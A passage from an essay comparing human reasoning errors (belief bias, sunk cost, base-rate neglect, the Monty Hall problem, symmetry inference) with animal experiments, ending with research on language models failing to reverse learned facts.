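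Schooling makes a large difference to how people handle syllogisms. In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told villagers in Central Asia that all bears in the far north were white, named a place there and asked what colour its bears were. Many who had never been to school wouldn't answer, because they could only speak about what they had seen and they hadn't seen those bears. That is a good argument, so they could reason, but they wouldn't reason from a premise they had no way to check. Belief bias looks like a milder form of the same reluctance, in people whose teachers have trained them to ignore what they know when answering certain kinds of question. If so, we may need to explain the ability to set knowledge aside, which seems to be largely learned, rather than the bias.

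Success rates on the selection task also vary between groups. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that, on a modified version of the task, 19.0% of people tested in English succeeded, compared with 29.3% in Hebrew and 49.1% in Russian. The groups may have differed in education as well as language, so these results aren't good evidence that Russian makes people more logical. Still, the differences are hard to explain by a fixed mechanism that produces the same error in everyone, unless other factors can more than double the success rate despite that mechanism.

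People in the same country also differ. Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that students with higher scores on university entrance tests more often gave the textbook answers to several of these problems. *Belief Bias Effect in Older Adults* cites evidence that people with more working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds) do better at syllogisms. This fits the idea that the errors come from limits any reasoner might have, since such errors should become rarer as capacity grows. Stanovich and West also argued that if the people best able to think a problem through tend to agree with the textbook, the textbook probably has the right norm. That seems a reasonable presumption, though students who do well in tests may also be good at guessing what a tester wants.

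Statistical training helps more with some versions of a problem than others. When Tversky and Kahneman had students rank eight statements about Linda, 85% of doctoral students in decision science put the conjunction above "bank teller", nearly as many as the 89% of undergraduates with no statistics. In a simpler version that used ratings, only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made this error. The students had learned the rule in their courses, but not when to look for it. In the dice problem, 76% of another group of students chose the valid argument over the bad one when shown both. In the Linda problem, only 35% had preferred the corresponding valid argument.

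Instructions alone can do little to reduce belief bias. Newstead, Pollard, Evans and Allen reported in 1992 that the bias disappeared when instructions stressed that a conclusion must follow *necessarily*. But it persisted in the first experiment of *Debiasing by instruction*, which set out to repeat and extend that work. Taken with the statistics courses, this fits a tendency that is easy to trigger and that people can sometimes learn to override, not an inability that comes with having a human brain. The tendency itself could still be fixed, but studies of people alone can't show whether it is or whether every human environment happens to teach it.

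### Reasons as something to give other people

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the French cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved for dealing with other people. We give reasons to justify what we have done and to persuade others, and we examine other people's reasons to avoid being misled. Mercier and Sperber think psychologists have been testing reasoning on the wrong task. In Nautilus' *The Problem with the Way Scientists Study Reason*, Sacha Altay, a doctoral student who worked with Mercier, compares testing solitary people on abstract logic to judging a cherry pitter by how well it hammers. Most of the inferences an animal needs don't require reasons. Altay gives the example of a desert ant that finds the short way home by keeping track of its direction and distance, though it can't explain why the route is right.

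The theory predicts that people who want to persuade will look for points in their own favour. They needn't look hard, because the listener will object if the first reason isn't good enough. It also predicts that people will be more demanding of others' arguments than of their own. They would therefore reason better in a discussion than alone, and judge arguments better than they produce them.

Mercier and his colleagues tested this in an experiment on what they call selective laziness. People solved reasoning problems and gave their reasons, and later saw some of their own reasons presented as somebody else's. Many of those who didn't spot the trick rejected arguments they had been satisfied with a few minutes earlier. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* reports related experiments that used opinions instead of arguments. People estimated life expectancy in various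 countries, then saw their own answer beside an adviser's and could revise it. For one question, the researchers presented an arbitrary figure as the person's own answer and the person's real answer as the advice. People gave more weight to the arbitrary figure. They can't have been relying on their reasons for it, since they never had any. Well-earned confidence doesn't seem to explain the preference for one's own answers either, because people who stuck to theirs were no more accurate than those who didn't.

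The most striking support for the theory comes from group discussion. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Altay reports that people do poorly when they work on this problem alone, but when they can argue about it, the right answer "spreads like wildfire". One person who sees the answer can explain it to the others, who recognise a good argument even though they didn't come up with it.

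This result is weaker evidence about how reasoning evolved than about how groups work. Even if reasoning had evolved for solitary planning, discussion would still help with the bat and ball, because a group is more likely than one person to include someone who gets the answer right and can prove it. Many questions have no such proof, and people who already agree can talk one another into more extreme views. Solitary reasoning also succeeds too often for the cherry pitter comparison to be entirely fair. A mathematician can work alone for months, and a hunter following tracks may have nobody to convince. Mercier and Sperber can answer that these are later uses of an ability that evolved for argument, as reading is a later use of vision. That is possible, but it makes their theory harder to test by listing what people can do. The difference between how people make arguments and how they judge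 them is better evidence for the theory, because other accounts give less reason to expect it.

People give reasons for social purposes, and this can also hide where a belief came from. In *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, American and Japanese participants judged which of two lines was longer, and most chose the wrong one. In all but one group, which was in Japan, most of those who were wrong then accepted the correct answer from a supposed expert, who was really a previous participant. When they argued for their new answer, many never mentioned the expert. About 24% of the Americans and 11% of the Japanese appealed to how the lines looked, although the other line had looked longer to them at first. The next listener would hear this weak argument about appearances and miss the better argument that someone reliable had given the answer.

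### What gossip is good for

Attacking the speaker, pointing to what everyone believes and citing an authority are listed as separate fallacies, but each replaces direct evidence about a claim with information about people. Humans collect a great deal of this information, much of it through gossip, and constantly use it to decide whom to believe. If you have heard that a builder's last two roofs leaked, you have a reason to doubt what he says about yours, even if you know nothing about roofs.

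Oswald and Hart (2013) propose that fallacies of this sort persuade by keeping listeners from reaching the objection. People's defences against being misled, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance, depend partly on who is speaking, and an arguer can exploit this. If a politician dwells on a rival's divorce, the audience starts judging whether the rival is trustworthy and has less attention left for the rival's budget figures. It is reasonable to ask whom to trust, but here the audience is judging the budget figures by the rival's marriage.

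A species that neither argued nor gossiped would have no use for most of this. Its members might learn from experience that one neighbour's alarm calls were unreliable, but they couldn't learn about a reputation from others, so a speaker couldn't exploit one. If Mercier and Sperber are right, they also shouldn't favour their own side when looking for reasons, since they would never have needed to defend one. The species could still choose the 4 if it was used to a world where oyster eaters are rare, and it might still accept a bad argument for something it already knew. The explanations for the Linda error lead to different predictions. If Gigerenzer is right, people make it because they expect a speaker's description to be relevant, and a species without conversation would have no such expectation. If the cause is representativeness, any mind that judges how likely something is by how well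 it matches a type could make the same error.

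## Which human errors other animals make

Pigeons and monkeys have limited time and memory, as people do, but nobody has taught them statistics and they don't have to justify their choices. A mistake they share with us therefore can't depend on language, schooling or the wish to look consistent, while a mistake only people make may come from one of these or from the human brain. Both inferences assume that the animals and the people faced the same problem, which is hard to arrange.

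### Finishing what you started

People who commit the sunk cost fallacy continue a project because of what they have already spent on it, though only future costs and benefits should affect the decision. Biologists call it the Concorde fallacy, after the supersonic airliner that the British and French governments kept funding when they knew it would lose money.

The psychologists Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton argued in 1999 that other animals don't commit the sunk cost fallacy. On their account, people learn a rule against waste and apply it to money that is already gone, whereas animals have no such rule. Arkes and Ayton reviewed the apparent cases in wild animals and found that future costs and benefits could explain all of them, according to Fujimaki and Sakagami's *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy in Pigeons* (2016). For instance, a bird that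 defends chicks more fiercely than eggs may be responding to the chicks' better chance of surviving, not to the food it has already brought them.

In a laboratory, the experimenter can fix the future costs. In 2005 Navarro and Fantino gave pigeons a key that produced food after 10 pecks on half the trials, after 40 on a quarter, and after 80 or 160 on an eighth each. By pecking another key, a pigeon could abandon the trial and start a new one. The average number of pecks it still needed was:

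- at the start: ½ × 10 + ¼ × 40 + ⅛ × 80 + ⅛ × 160 = 45
- after 10 pecks without food: ½ × 30 + ¼ × 70 + ¼ × 150 = 70

A pigeon should therefore give up after ten pecks. Three of the four pigeons kept going, but all four gave up when the key changed colour after the tenth peck, so the three may not have known when to stop.

Fujimaki and Sakagami think this differs too much from the human error to count as the same one. In a standard questionnaire, people imagine running an airline company that has spent most of $10 million on a plane that radar can't detect. The project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a faster and cheaper one. Many people would still spend the last 10%, though most wouldn't start such a project if they had spent nothing. These people know about the rival, just as the two governments knew about Concorde's prospects.

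Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, describes an experiment that he and two colleagues designed to remove the uncertainty. Pigeons learned that a green key produced food after 30 pecks and a red key after 10. The experimenters interrupted them partway through the 30 pecks on green and let them choose between finishing green and starting on red. Pigeons that had made as few as ten pecks went back to green for the remaining 20, even though red would have taken only ten. If they hadn't yet pecked green, they preferred red. Some uncertainty may have remained, because a pigeon could only know how many pecks were left by keeping track of those it had made. But the result is hard to explain if past effort has no influence.

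Monkeys persist too. Watzek and Brosnan (2020), in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*, trained monkeys to keep a cursor on a moving target with a joystick. They earned a food pellet after one second on half the trials, after five seconds on a quarter and after seven on the rest. If nothing came after one second, a monkey needed another five seconds on average (½ × 4 + ½ × 6), while a fresh trial would take only 3.5. It could do better still by giving up after one second every time. It would then succeed on every second attempt, and earn a pellet for every two seconds of tracking. (These figures leave out the time it takes to catch the target again.)

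The monkeys gave up more often as testing went on, but they still completed at least a quarter of the long trials. The monkeys, especially the capuchins, also gave up more often when the background changed colour after one second, but many still persisted. The rhesus macaques persisted more than the capuchins. They had also learned to track the target much faster, and Watzek and Brosnan suggest that persisting took them less effort. This fits the idea that limited reasoners use rules of thumb, since a rule like "finish what you start" does little harm when finishing is easy.

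With the same amount of time left, the monkeys were also more likely to finish if they had already tracked the target for longer. Sweis and colleagues had reported in 2018 that mice, rats and people waiting for a reward also became more likely to stay to the end the longer they had waited, although a sound always indicated how much time was left. Part of this apparent sunk cost effect could be an illusion caused by differences in patience between trials. Suppose an animal is patient on half its trials and always finishes them. On the other half it is impatient, and has an even chance of quitting in each second. With two seconds left, it will finish 75% of the trials on which it has already waited one second, and 92% of those on which it has waited three. The time it has already waited doesn't affect its decisions, but the trials that have lasted longer are more likely to be the patient ones.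 Watzek and Brosnan's analysis allows for some monkeys being more patient than others, but not for the same monkey being more patient on some trials than on others.

Fujimaki and Sakagami also looked for a cause that people and pigeons might share. They gave four pigeons a choice between a key that required two pecks and one that required more. After some pecks on the second key, the pigeons preferred to stay with it only if they had also had trials in which pecking it had produced food. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a history of rewarded effort can lead pigeons to persist, as the rule against waste may lead people to.

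Arkes and Ayton were probably wrong that animals don't make this error. They could still be right about part of the human version, because hating waste gives some people, but not pigeons, a reason to finish the plane. But a mind can persist for too long without that reason.

### Losses, jackpots and near misses

People take more risks when a choice is presented in terms of losses rather than gains, even if the possible outcomes are the same. Watzek and Brosnan say that starlings, capuchins and rhesus macaques are the only other animals that have shown this framing effect, though researchers haven't tested many species. Experimenters can create a loss for an animal by showing it more food than it will get and then taking some away. But the animal might dislike this for another reason, such as having to wait longer to eat while the experimenter removes the food. To show that monkeys and people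 share a dislike of losses, an experiment has to match the delays as well as the amounts of food.

Some pigeons gamble even when it gets them less food. In an experiment that Zentall describes, pigeons could peck on the right for three pellets of food every time, or on the left for a 20% chance of ten pellets and otherwise nothing. They strongly preferred the left, even though it gave only two pellets on average. People who play slot machines often say they do it for entertainment, but hungry pigeons seem unlikely to gamble for that reason.

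A coloured light came on after each choice and showed whether food was coming. Zentall thinks the pigeons judged the left side by the light that meant ten pellets and gave little weight to the light that meant none. In a related experiment, pigeons came to prefer a side that gave food half the time, with a light to signal each win, to a side that gave food every time. When the experimenters raised the chance of winning from 50% to 75%, the pigeons liked that side less, though pigeons comparing total food would have liked it more. Zentall thinks a win is more exciting when it is less expected, and suggests that the same is true of people. Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues (2014) report in *Nonhuman gamblers* that rats also keep choosing a large but unlikely reward even though this gets them less food overall, at least if the same flash of light accompanies wins and losses.

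Zentall lists two gambling errors as uniquely human. One is being attracted to near misses, such as two matching pictures on a slot machine followed by a different one. People prefer machines that produce more near misses, even though these pay nothing. When he and his colleagues gave pigeons a similar choice, the pigeons tended to avoid the near misses. Zentall suggests that people have learned from games of skill, such as basketball, that nearly succeeding is a sign of progress. But Paglieri and colleagues cite experiments in which rats, which have no experience of such games, responded to two lights out of three as if they might have won. The error therefore doesn't seem to be unique to humans.

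Zentall's other example is the gambler's fallacy. He expects an animal that has found food on the left four times in a row to try the left again, for much the same reason Boudry gave, but he doesn't report an experiment that tests this.

### Teaching a pigeon to ignore the odds

Suppose 10% of the people with certain symptoms have flu, and a test for flu is right 80% of the time. Of 100 people with the symptoms, the test will be positive for 8 of the 10 who have flu and for 18 of the 90 who don't. Someone who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 26 chance of having flu, or 31%. Many people say the chance is about 80%. They think about the test's accuracy and forget that flu was unlikely to begin with. This error is called base-rate neglect.

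Pigeons can face a similar problem with coloured lights. After seeing a blue or green sample light, the pigeon chooses between a blue key and a green key. Suppose pecking the blue key is rewarded two times out of three, whichever sample came first. The sample is then irrelevant, and the best policy is to peck blue every time. People given tasks like this tend to be swayed by the sample, but according to *Teaching Pigeons to Commit Base-Rate Neglect*, pigeons in a comparable task give proper weight to both the sample and the base rates.

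The experimenters then gave pigeons extensive training in which the sample was a useful guide to the right answer, and these pigeons neglected the base rates too. This is good evidence for learning, the third of the four explanations of error, because training produced the error in a species that had previously avoided it. People arrive at the laboratory with years of similar training. They have matched shapes to holes and words to pictures since they were small, and matching has nearly always been correct.

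Zentall reports base-rate neglect in pigeons without special training, but his evidence is weaker. In his experiment, samples that called for the red key were twice as common as samples that called for the green key, but a correct choice of red was rewarded with food only half the time, while a correct choice of green was always rewarded. A pigeon that had forgotten the sample would therefore get food on a third of the trials whichever key it pecked (⅔ × ½ for red, ⅓ × 1 for green). After a delay, when the pigeons had probably forgotten the sample, they strongly preferred red. Zentall calls this neglect because the two keys were equally likely to produce food. But the preference didn't reduce the amount of food they got, and red was the matching key more often, so one could just as well say that the pigeons were using the base rate of the samples.

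Experience can also make people less flexible than monkeys. Watzek and Brosnan mention earlier work in which capuchins and macaques were more likely than people to abandon a learned routine when a shortcut became available. This may not show better judgment, since the routine was probably harder for the monkeys, which gave them more reason to abandon it. The monkeys were also more willing than people to prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C when this was advantageous, as it can be in the foraging models of McNamara, Trimmer and Houston.

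### Pigeons and the three doors

In the Monty Hall problem, named after the host of an American game show, a contestant chooses one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, then offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining door. The first choice is right one time in three, and revealing a goat doesn't change that, because the host can always find one to reveal. Staying therefore wins a third of the time, and switching wins the other two thirds.

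Most people think that the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car, and keep their first choice. Across 13 studies, an average of 85.5% stayed, according to *Responses to Modified Monty Hall Dilemmas in Capuchin Monkeys, Rhesus Macaques, and Humans* (Watzek, Whitham and colleagues, 2018). When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant published the correct answer in 1990, thousands of readers wrote in, many of them furious.

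Herbranson and Schroeder (2010), in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, tested six pigeons on a version of the Monty Hall problem. Three keys lit up and the pigeon pecked one. All the keys went dark for a second, then the pecked key and one other lit up again, and the pigeon got grain if it then pecked the winning key. The pigeons switched to the other key on 36% of trials on the first day and 96% on the thirtieth. Six students played a similar game on a touch screen, without any story about doors or goats. They switched on 57% of trials at first and only 66% after 200 trials.

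In a reversed version, where staying won two thirds of the time, another six pigeons cut their switching from 30% of trials to 4% in 15 days. Students kept switching on about 30% of trials. The pigeons were evidently following the rewards, and didn't need to understand why switching or staying worked. The students' switching rates stayed close to the rates at which switching won, which is probability matching again. Matching wins about 56% of the time, compared with 67% for always making the better choice.

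This comparison gave the pigeons a large advantage, because they had more than 2,500 trials. Herbranson and Schroeder reasonably reply that the students hardly improved over their last 150 trials. But the pigeons weren't quick learners either, since it took about 25 days on average for their choices to stabilize.

Mazur and Kahlbaugh (2012), in *Choice behavior of pigeons (Columba livia), college students, and preschool children*, got a different result. Their students began to switch on most trials much sooner than their pigeons did. Some students, pigeons and preschoolers came close to switching every time, but most did not. Many of the preschoolers always switched or always stayed from the start, whatever happened. When Mazur and Kahlbaugh raised the chance that switching would win to 90%, all the students and all but one of the pigeons learned to switch nearly every time. They concluded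 that much of the difficulty is in noticing the difference between winning two times in three and one time in three. A limited reasoner of any species would have this trouble, since it takes many trials to tell a moderate advantage from luck.

In *The Monty Hall dilemma in pigeons*, Stagner, Rayburn-Reeves and Zentall (2013) trained 12 more pigeons for 70 sessions. Half had to peck their first choice 20 times instead of once. The pigeons in each study switched on the following percentages of trials.

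| Pigeons | First session | Session 30 | Session 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbranson and Schroeder | 36% | 96% | – |
| Mazur and Kahlbaugh | – | about 60% | – |
| Stagner and colleagues, one peck | 44% | 62% | 79% |
| Stagner and colleagues, 20 pecks | 39% | 75% | 81% |

Herbranson and Schroeder's six pigeons look exceptional. In the later study, one pigeon stayed on nearly every trial at session 30 but switched on 96% of trials by session 70. The pigeons that never learned the best policy generally disliked one of the keys. So pigeons can solve the task with enough practice, but it isn't clear that they solve it better than people do.

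The 20 pecks were meant to test whether effort makes pigeons stick with a choice, but the pigeons that had to make them learned to switch sooner. They took an average of six sessions to reach switching on 70% of trials, compared with 38.5 for the others. Stagner and colleagues suggest that the extra pecks may have helped the pigeons remember which key they had chosen, and so notice that switching won more often. Past effort therefore doesn't always make a pigeon persist, and in some tasks it makes the consequences of persisting easier to learn.

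Live Science's *Pigeons Beat Humans at Solving 'Monty Hall' Problem* quotes Herbranson's explanation for why humans find the problem hard, which is that people learn rules of thumb from education and life that are usually but not always correct. One such rule is plausibly that two options must have equal chances. Watzek and colleagues cite a study in which 17-year-olds overwhelmingly said that the chances were equal, while 12-year-olds were just as likely to say that staying was better. On this evidence, schooling changes the reason for the error but doesn't remove it.

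### Playing a game and reading a puzzle

A pigeon that has pecked through thousands of trials of the Monty Hall problem can learn from experience which choice is rewarded more often, while someone who only reads the problem has to work out the answer. Watzek and colleagues separated the effect of species from the effect of practice by giving a computer version to 100 students, 24 capuchins and seven rhesus macaques. On each trial, the subjects chose one of three or eight circles, all but two circles disappeared, and the subjects chose again. All three species quickly learned to switch, especially with eight circles, where switching wins seven times out of eight.

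The students then read the game show puzzle on paper, along with 164 others who had done unrelated computer tasks. *Perceptions and Probabilities* (Southern, Stagner Bodily and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 19.8% chose to switch. Students who had just played several hundred rounds of the computer game still showed the usual preference for staying. If the experimenters had given the game only to the monkeys and the written puzzle only to the students, they would have found a striking difference between the two groups that came from the tasks rather than the species.

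Southern and colleagues had students play a three-option game on a computer, then one with eight options, then the first game again. What they learned with eight options carried over to three. A habit of switching seems to transfer between games that look alike without becoming a belief about probability that a person can apply to a puzzle described in words. The students had learned a good policy but not a good argument for it, and the same may be true of an animal that switches every time.

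Animals and people can respond to the same change in the Monty Hall game for unrelated reasons. When someone else makes the first choice, people become more likely to switch, perhaps because they would feel less regret about giving up a door they hadn't chosen. Pigeons become less likely to switch. Watzek and colleagues describe an analysis that attributes this to pigeons' preferences for particular keys. A pigeon that makes the first choice itself can peck its favourite key and then learn to switch away from it. If the experimenter makes the first choice, the pigeon uses its only free choice on its favourite key and never learns that switching wins more often.

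The same difficulty affects tests of good reasoning. To test whether an animal can reason by elimination, an experimenter can hide food under one of two cups and show the animal that one cup is empty. If the animal chooses the other cup, it may have reasoned "A or B, not A, so B" (a disjunctive syllogism), or it may just avoid cups it has seen to be empty. A better test uses two pairs of cups. The experimenter hides one grape in each pair and reveals an empty cup in the first. The other cup in that pair must hold a grape, while each cup in the second pair has an even chance of holding one. An animal that merely avoids the empty cup should choose among the other three equally often, but one that reasons by elimination should choose the certain grape. It should also do this from the first trials, because with enough practice it could learn to pick the cup next to the empty one without reasoning.

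Transitive inference, which means combining "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" into "A is bigger than C", raises a similar problem. Zentall (2023) argues in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* that so many species pass tests of it that there may be a simpler explanation. Suppose a pigeon learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then prefers B when it first sees B with D. It might have combined two premises, but it could also have kept a score for each letter that rises when choosing that letter is rewarded and falls when it isn't. The pigeon soon stops choosing B over A, because A is always rewarded, but it keeps choosing D over C by mistake for longer, because C is only sometimes rewarded. B could therefore end up with a higher score than D, and the pigeon would choose correctly without inferring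 anything about order.

A simple explanation for an animal's behaviour may also apply to ours. Pigeons that had to peck a white light 20 times to get a green light, but only once to get a red one, later preferred green, although both led to the same food. People also tend to value what they have worked for, and psychologists have explained this as a way of justifying the effort to oneself. Zentall thinks the pigeons preferred green because it came as a greater relief than red. Children and adults showed the same preference in similar tasks, and most of the adults couldn't say why. Perhaps their preference didn't come from justifying the effort either, and they would have given a reason only later, if someone asked.

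An animal may fail a test because of the apparatus rather than a lack of ability. Harry Harlow gave monkeys a long series of problems in which one of two objects hid a reward. They gradually learned how to learn, and after a single try with a new pair they chose correctly about 98% of the time. Rats trained with objects reached only about 75%, but when other researchers gave them smells instead, they improved almost as well as the monkeys. Zentall is sympathetic to Euan Macphail's 1987 hypothesis that vertebrates have much the same intellectual abilities once one allows for their different senses, movements and motives. But he admits that it may be impossible to refute, since anyone who believes it can blame a failure on a test that didn't suit the animal. Errors that experimenters can switch on and off within one species, as they did with base rates in pigeons, are therefore safer evidence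 than the absence of an error in a species.

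## Reversing a learned association in humans, other primates and language models

In *Symmetry in Reasoning, and Reasoning in Symmetry*, Hattori gives the example of a friend who promises to phone if he passes his exam. Many people would answer his call with "congratulations", though he could be phoning about something else. They would be affirming the consequent by inferring from the call that he had passed. In symmetry inference, a simpler version of this step, someone who has learned only that A leads to B also expects B to lead to A. People seem to do this readily and other animals seem to find it hard, which makes it the strongest candidate so far for a fallacy specific to humans.

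Researchers usually use a matching task to test whether a subject can reverse a learned association. The subject has to pick shape B1 rather than B2 after seeing A1, and B2 rather than B1 after seeing A2. Once it does this reliably, the experimenter shows B1 first and offers a choice between A1 and A2. A subject that has linked the shapes in both directions will pick A1 without any more training.

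### What a word learner needs

A child who has learned to look at a rabbit when she hears "rabbit" also has to learn to say the word when she sees the animal. In *The symmetry contingency bias*, Imai (2026) argues that children couldn't acquire word meanings without assuming that such links run both ways. Imai adds that the assumption is logically false, since all dogs are animals but not all animals are dogs.

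A child may be able to learn words without assuming that learned associations can be reversed. Parents repeatedly name things while showing them, so she gets practice going both from thing to word and from word to thing. The assumption would still save her time, because she could use a word in both directions after learning it in only one.

Imai, Murai and colleagues (2021), in *The contingency symmetry bias (affirming the consequent fallacy)*, compared 8-month-old infants with adult chimpanzees. According to van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, the infants reversed the associations spontaneously, while the chimpanzees struggled. *The contingency symmetry bias as a foundation of word learning* also reports the bias in 8-month-olds on a matching task, and stresses that infants of this age haven't started active word learning. The bias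 is therefore unlikely to come from using words, but it could come from hearing them, since the infants have been listening to people talk for eight months.

Ai, a chimpanzee who lived at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, had learned visual signs for objects and had far more practice with symbols than any infant. Tomonaga (2008), in *(Non-)Emergence of Symmetry in Chimpanzees*, reports that she didn't spontaneously reverse the links between signs and objects, but improved gradually over repeated rounds of training and testing.

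### Twenty baboons

In *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)*, Chartier and Fagot (2022) taught 20 baboons two pairs of shapes on touch screens that the animals could use whenever they liked. Each baboon practised until it was right at least 80% of the time on both pairs, which took about 2,600 trials on average. The researchers then showed the second shape of each pair first. In one version they kept the pairs together, so a baboon that had learned to pick B1 after A1 now had to pick A1 after B1. In the other version they broke up the pairs and rewarded picking A2 after B1. Every baboon did both versions, with different shapes.

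The baboons should have started at about 80% on the intact pairs and 20% on the broken ones if they had linked the shapes fully in both directions, or at 50% on both if they had learned only one direction. Over the first 40 trials, they averaged 54.1% and 45.6% respectively, a small but statistically reliable difference. They also mastered the intact pairs sooner, in 42 blocks of 40 trials compared with 77. Chartier and Fagot conclude that baboons store the reverse link but have difficulty using it. One possible reason is that the shapes also switched positions between the top and bottom of the screen.

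Chartier and Fagot found a stronger effect for whichever pair each baboon had learned better. When that pair stayed together, the baboons scored 66%, and 17 of the 20 were right on the first trial. However, much of this effect could come from a preference for one shape. Suppose a baboon's better pair was cross-then-ring and its other pair was square-then-star. After the ring, baboons correctly picked the cross 66% of the time. But the averages imply that they also picked the cross about 58% of the time after the star, which was wrong. Chartier and Fagot reject this explanation because the scores after the star didn't differ reliably from chance, but those scores do lean in the direction a preference would produce. Such a preference cancels out when both pairs are counted together, so the modest gap between 54.1% and 45.6% is safer evidence.

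### Surprise in the scanner

An animal might know the reverse link without acting on it, so van Kerkoerle and colleagues looked for the link in the brain. In their first experiment, 31 people and two macaques watched pictures of objects paired with made-up words. For two pairs the picture came first, and for the other two the word did, so neither order was unfamiliar. In the scanner, most trials repeated the learned pairs, but occasionally the second item belonged to a different pair. Extra brain activity after such a mismatch would be a sign of surprise.

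A few trials ran in the untrained order. Half of these matched and half didn't, so the subjects couldn't learn the correct reversed pairs from the test. In people, mismatches in either direction raised activity across a wide network that included language areas but extended beyond them. After the same three days of training as the people, the monkeys showed no sign of having learned the pairs. After about 960 more presentations of each pair, they reacted to mismatches in the trained direction, mostly in visual areas, but not to mismatches in the reversed direction.

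Because made-up words might not interest monkeys much, the researchers ran a second experiment, with 24 people and three monkeys, that used abstract shapes instead. They also gave the monkeys more reward after some objects than others. This time three days of training were enough for the monkeys, but they still showed no surprise in the untrained direction. People did show surprise in that direction. When they later rated how often they had seen each pair, they rated correct reversed pairs nearly as high as trained pairs, although the trained pairs had appeared seven times as often in the scanner.

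With only four monkeys in all, the scanner could have missed a response in the reverse direction. In some brain areas, the monkeys' response was significantly stronger in the trained direction than in the reverse. This is evidence that the two directions differ, but it doesn't rule out a weak reverse association like the baboons'. The claim that people reverse associations *fully* has a similar weakness, because it depends on finding no significant difference between the two directions.

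The people had also spent years learning words, letters and digits. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that 5-month-old infants, who haven't, also reverse associations.

### Doubts about infants, adults and animals

The reply relies on a 2019 experiment by Kabdebon and Dehaene-Lambertz. Infants heard three-syllable nonsense words whose syllable pattern predicted which picture would follow. When the researchers later showed the picture first, the infants' brain responses depended on whether a word with the matching pattern came next.

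Chartier and Rey (2020), in *Is symmetry inference an essential component of language?*, object that the infants did not need to infer anything, because their training had already included the reverse order. Each pair was repeated 12 times in a row (word, lion, word, lion). The pause between pairs (733 milliseconds) was about as long as the pause within a pair (980 milliseconds), so "lion, then word" was as easy to notice as "word, then lion". By Chartier and Rey's count, the infants had encountered each correct reversed pair about 14 times before the test and each incorrect one about three times.

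This seems a serious flaw. It doesn't necessarily affect the later study by Imai and colleagues, which used a different task, but the case for infants now depends heavily on that study.

Even the evidence on adults is thinner than textbooks suggest. Chartier and Fagot (2022) surveyed 37 human studies in *Associative symmetry* and accepted only three as real demonstrations. Only one of those, with five participants, suggested that people reverse associations spontaneously. The usual faults were training the backward pairs by accident and showing both items at once. A later experiment was designed to avoid these faults, and Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* summarises its result as strongly positive. The scanner study also avoids them, because its paired items came a tenth of a second apart, with at least three seconds between pairs. Adults therefore probably reverse associations spontaneously,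 though the early experiments didn't establish it.

Chartier and Rey also want researchers to look again at animals. An animal that has only seen B in second place may be confused by seeing it first, whatever it knows about A. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) describes an experiment in which pigeons also had trials where A followed A and B followed B, so they got used to seeing each item in both places. These pigeons then reversed the A–B pairs reliably. In another experiment, one of three chimpanzees succeeded, and it had had similar extra training.

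Chartier and Fagot cite reviews of 40 studies testing whether animals can reverse a learned association. The reviewer counted seven clear successes, five with pigeons, two with sea lions and none with primates. If this ability had grown steadily stronger along the evolutionary path to humans, monkeys should do better than pigeons. This evidence suggests that people differ from other animals in needing less help to reverse an association.

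### Whether reversing an association is a fallacy

People who reverse the association in these experiments aren't making a mistake, although Imai and colleagues also call the bias the "affirming the consequent fallacy" in their title. Each label went with exactly one object, so someone who sees the label and thinks of the object is right. By Bayes' theorem, if A and B are equally common, the probability of A given B is the same as that of B given A, so a person can safely swap one for the other. The two probabilities differ when B often happens without A. In a town that washes its streets, for example, the streets are often wet without rain. Hattori, in *Symmetry as a Heuristic in Reasoning*, likewise finds that reversing a causal link can work when the effect is rare. For example, if a friend who hardly ever phones calls you, it's reasonable to guess that they want to congratulate you.

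Thinking of A is also different from expecting A to come next. In Chartier and Fagot's example, someone who sees an uprooted tree may well think there has been a strong wind, but doesn't expect one to follow. They suggest that people and baboons keep separate records of which things go together and of which comes first, and that people have easier access to the first record.

Someone who affirms the consequent concludes from a fallen tree that there *must* have been a gale, even though the trunk might have been rotten. A memory that links gales and fallen trees in both directions doesn't commit anyone to that conclusion, but it could make the fallacy tempting by bringing a gale to mind before any other cause. If so, people who reverse associations most readily should also affirm the consequent most often. None of the experiments above checked this.

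The bias could also harm an animal. In *Cultural evolution causes the symmetry bias*, Nakahashi infers from the bias's absence in other animals that the reverse of a learned relationship must often be false in nature, and proposes that human culture made the bias beneficial. Words are a plausible example of this benefit, since people deliberately use them in both directions. But if pigeons and sea lions can reverse associations after suitable training, the premise that other animals lack the bias needs qualifying.

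### The reversal curse

Language models can make the opposite mistake and fail to reverse a statement when they should. In "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", the name and the description refer to the same person, so the reverse follows logically. Anyone who knows this fact should be able to say who the first woman in space was.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on a fact in one order often couldn't answer questions in the other. The researchers invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", wrote each in 30 different wordings, and gave OpenAI's GPT-3 further training on them. When the training sentences put the description first, the largest model supplied the right name for 96.7% of questions that also began with the description. When the sentences put the name first,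 it scored 50% on questions in the same order and 0% on questions in reverse. In reverse, it gave the right name no higher probability than a randomly chosen one. Using other models or more data made no difference, nor did adding other facts in both orders as examples of reversal.

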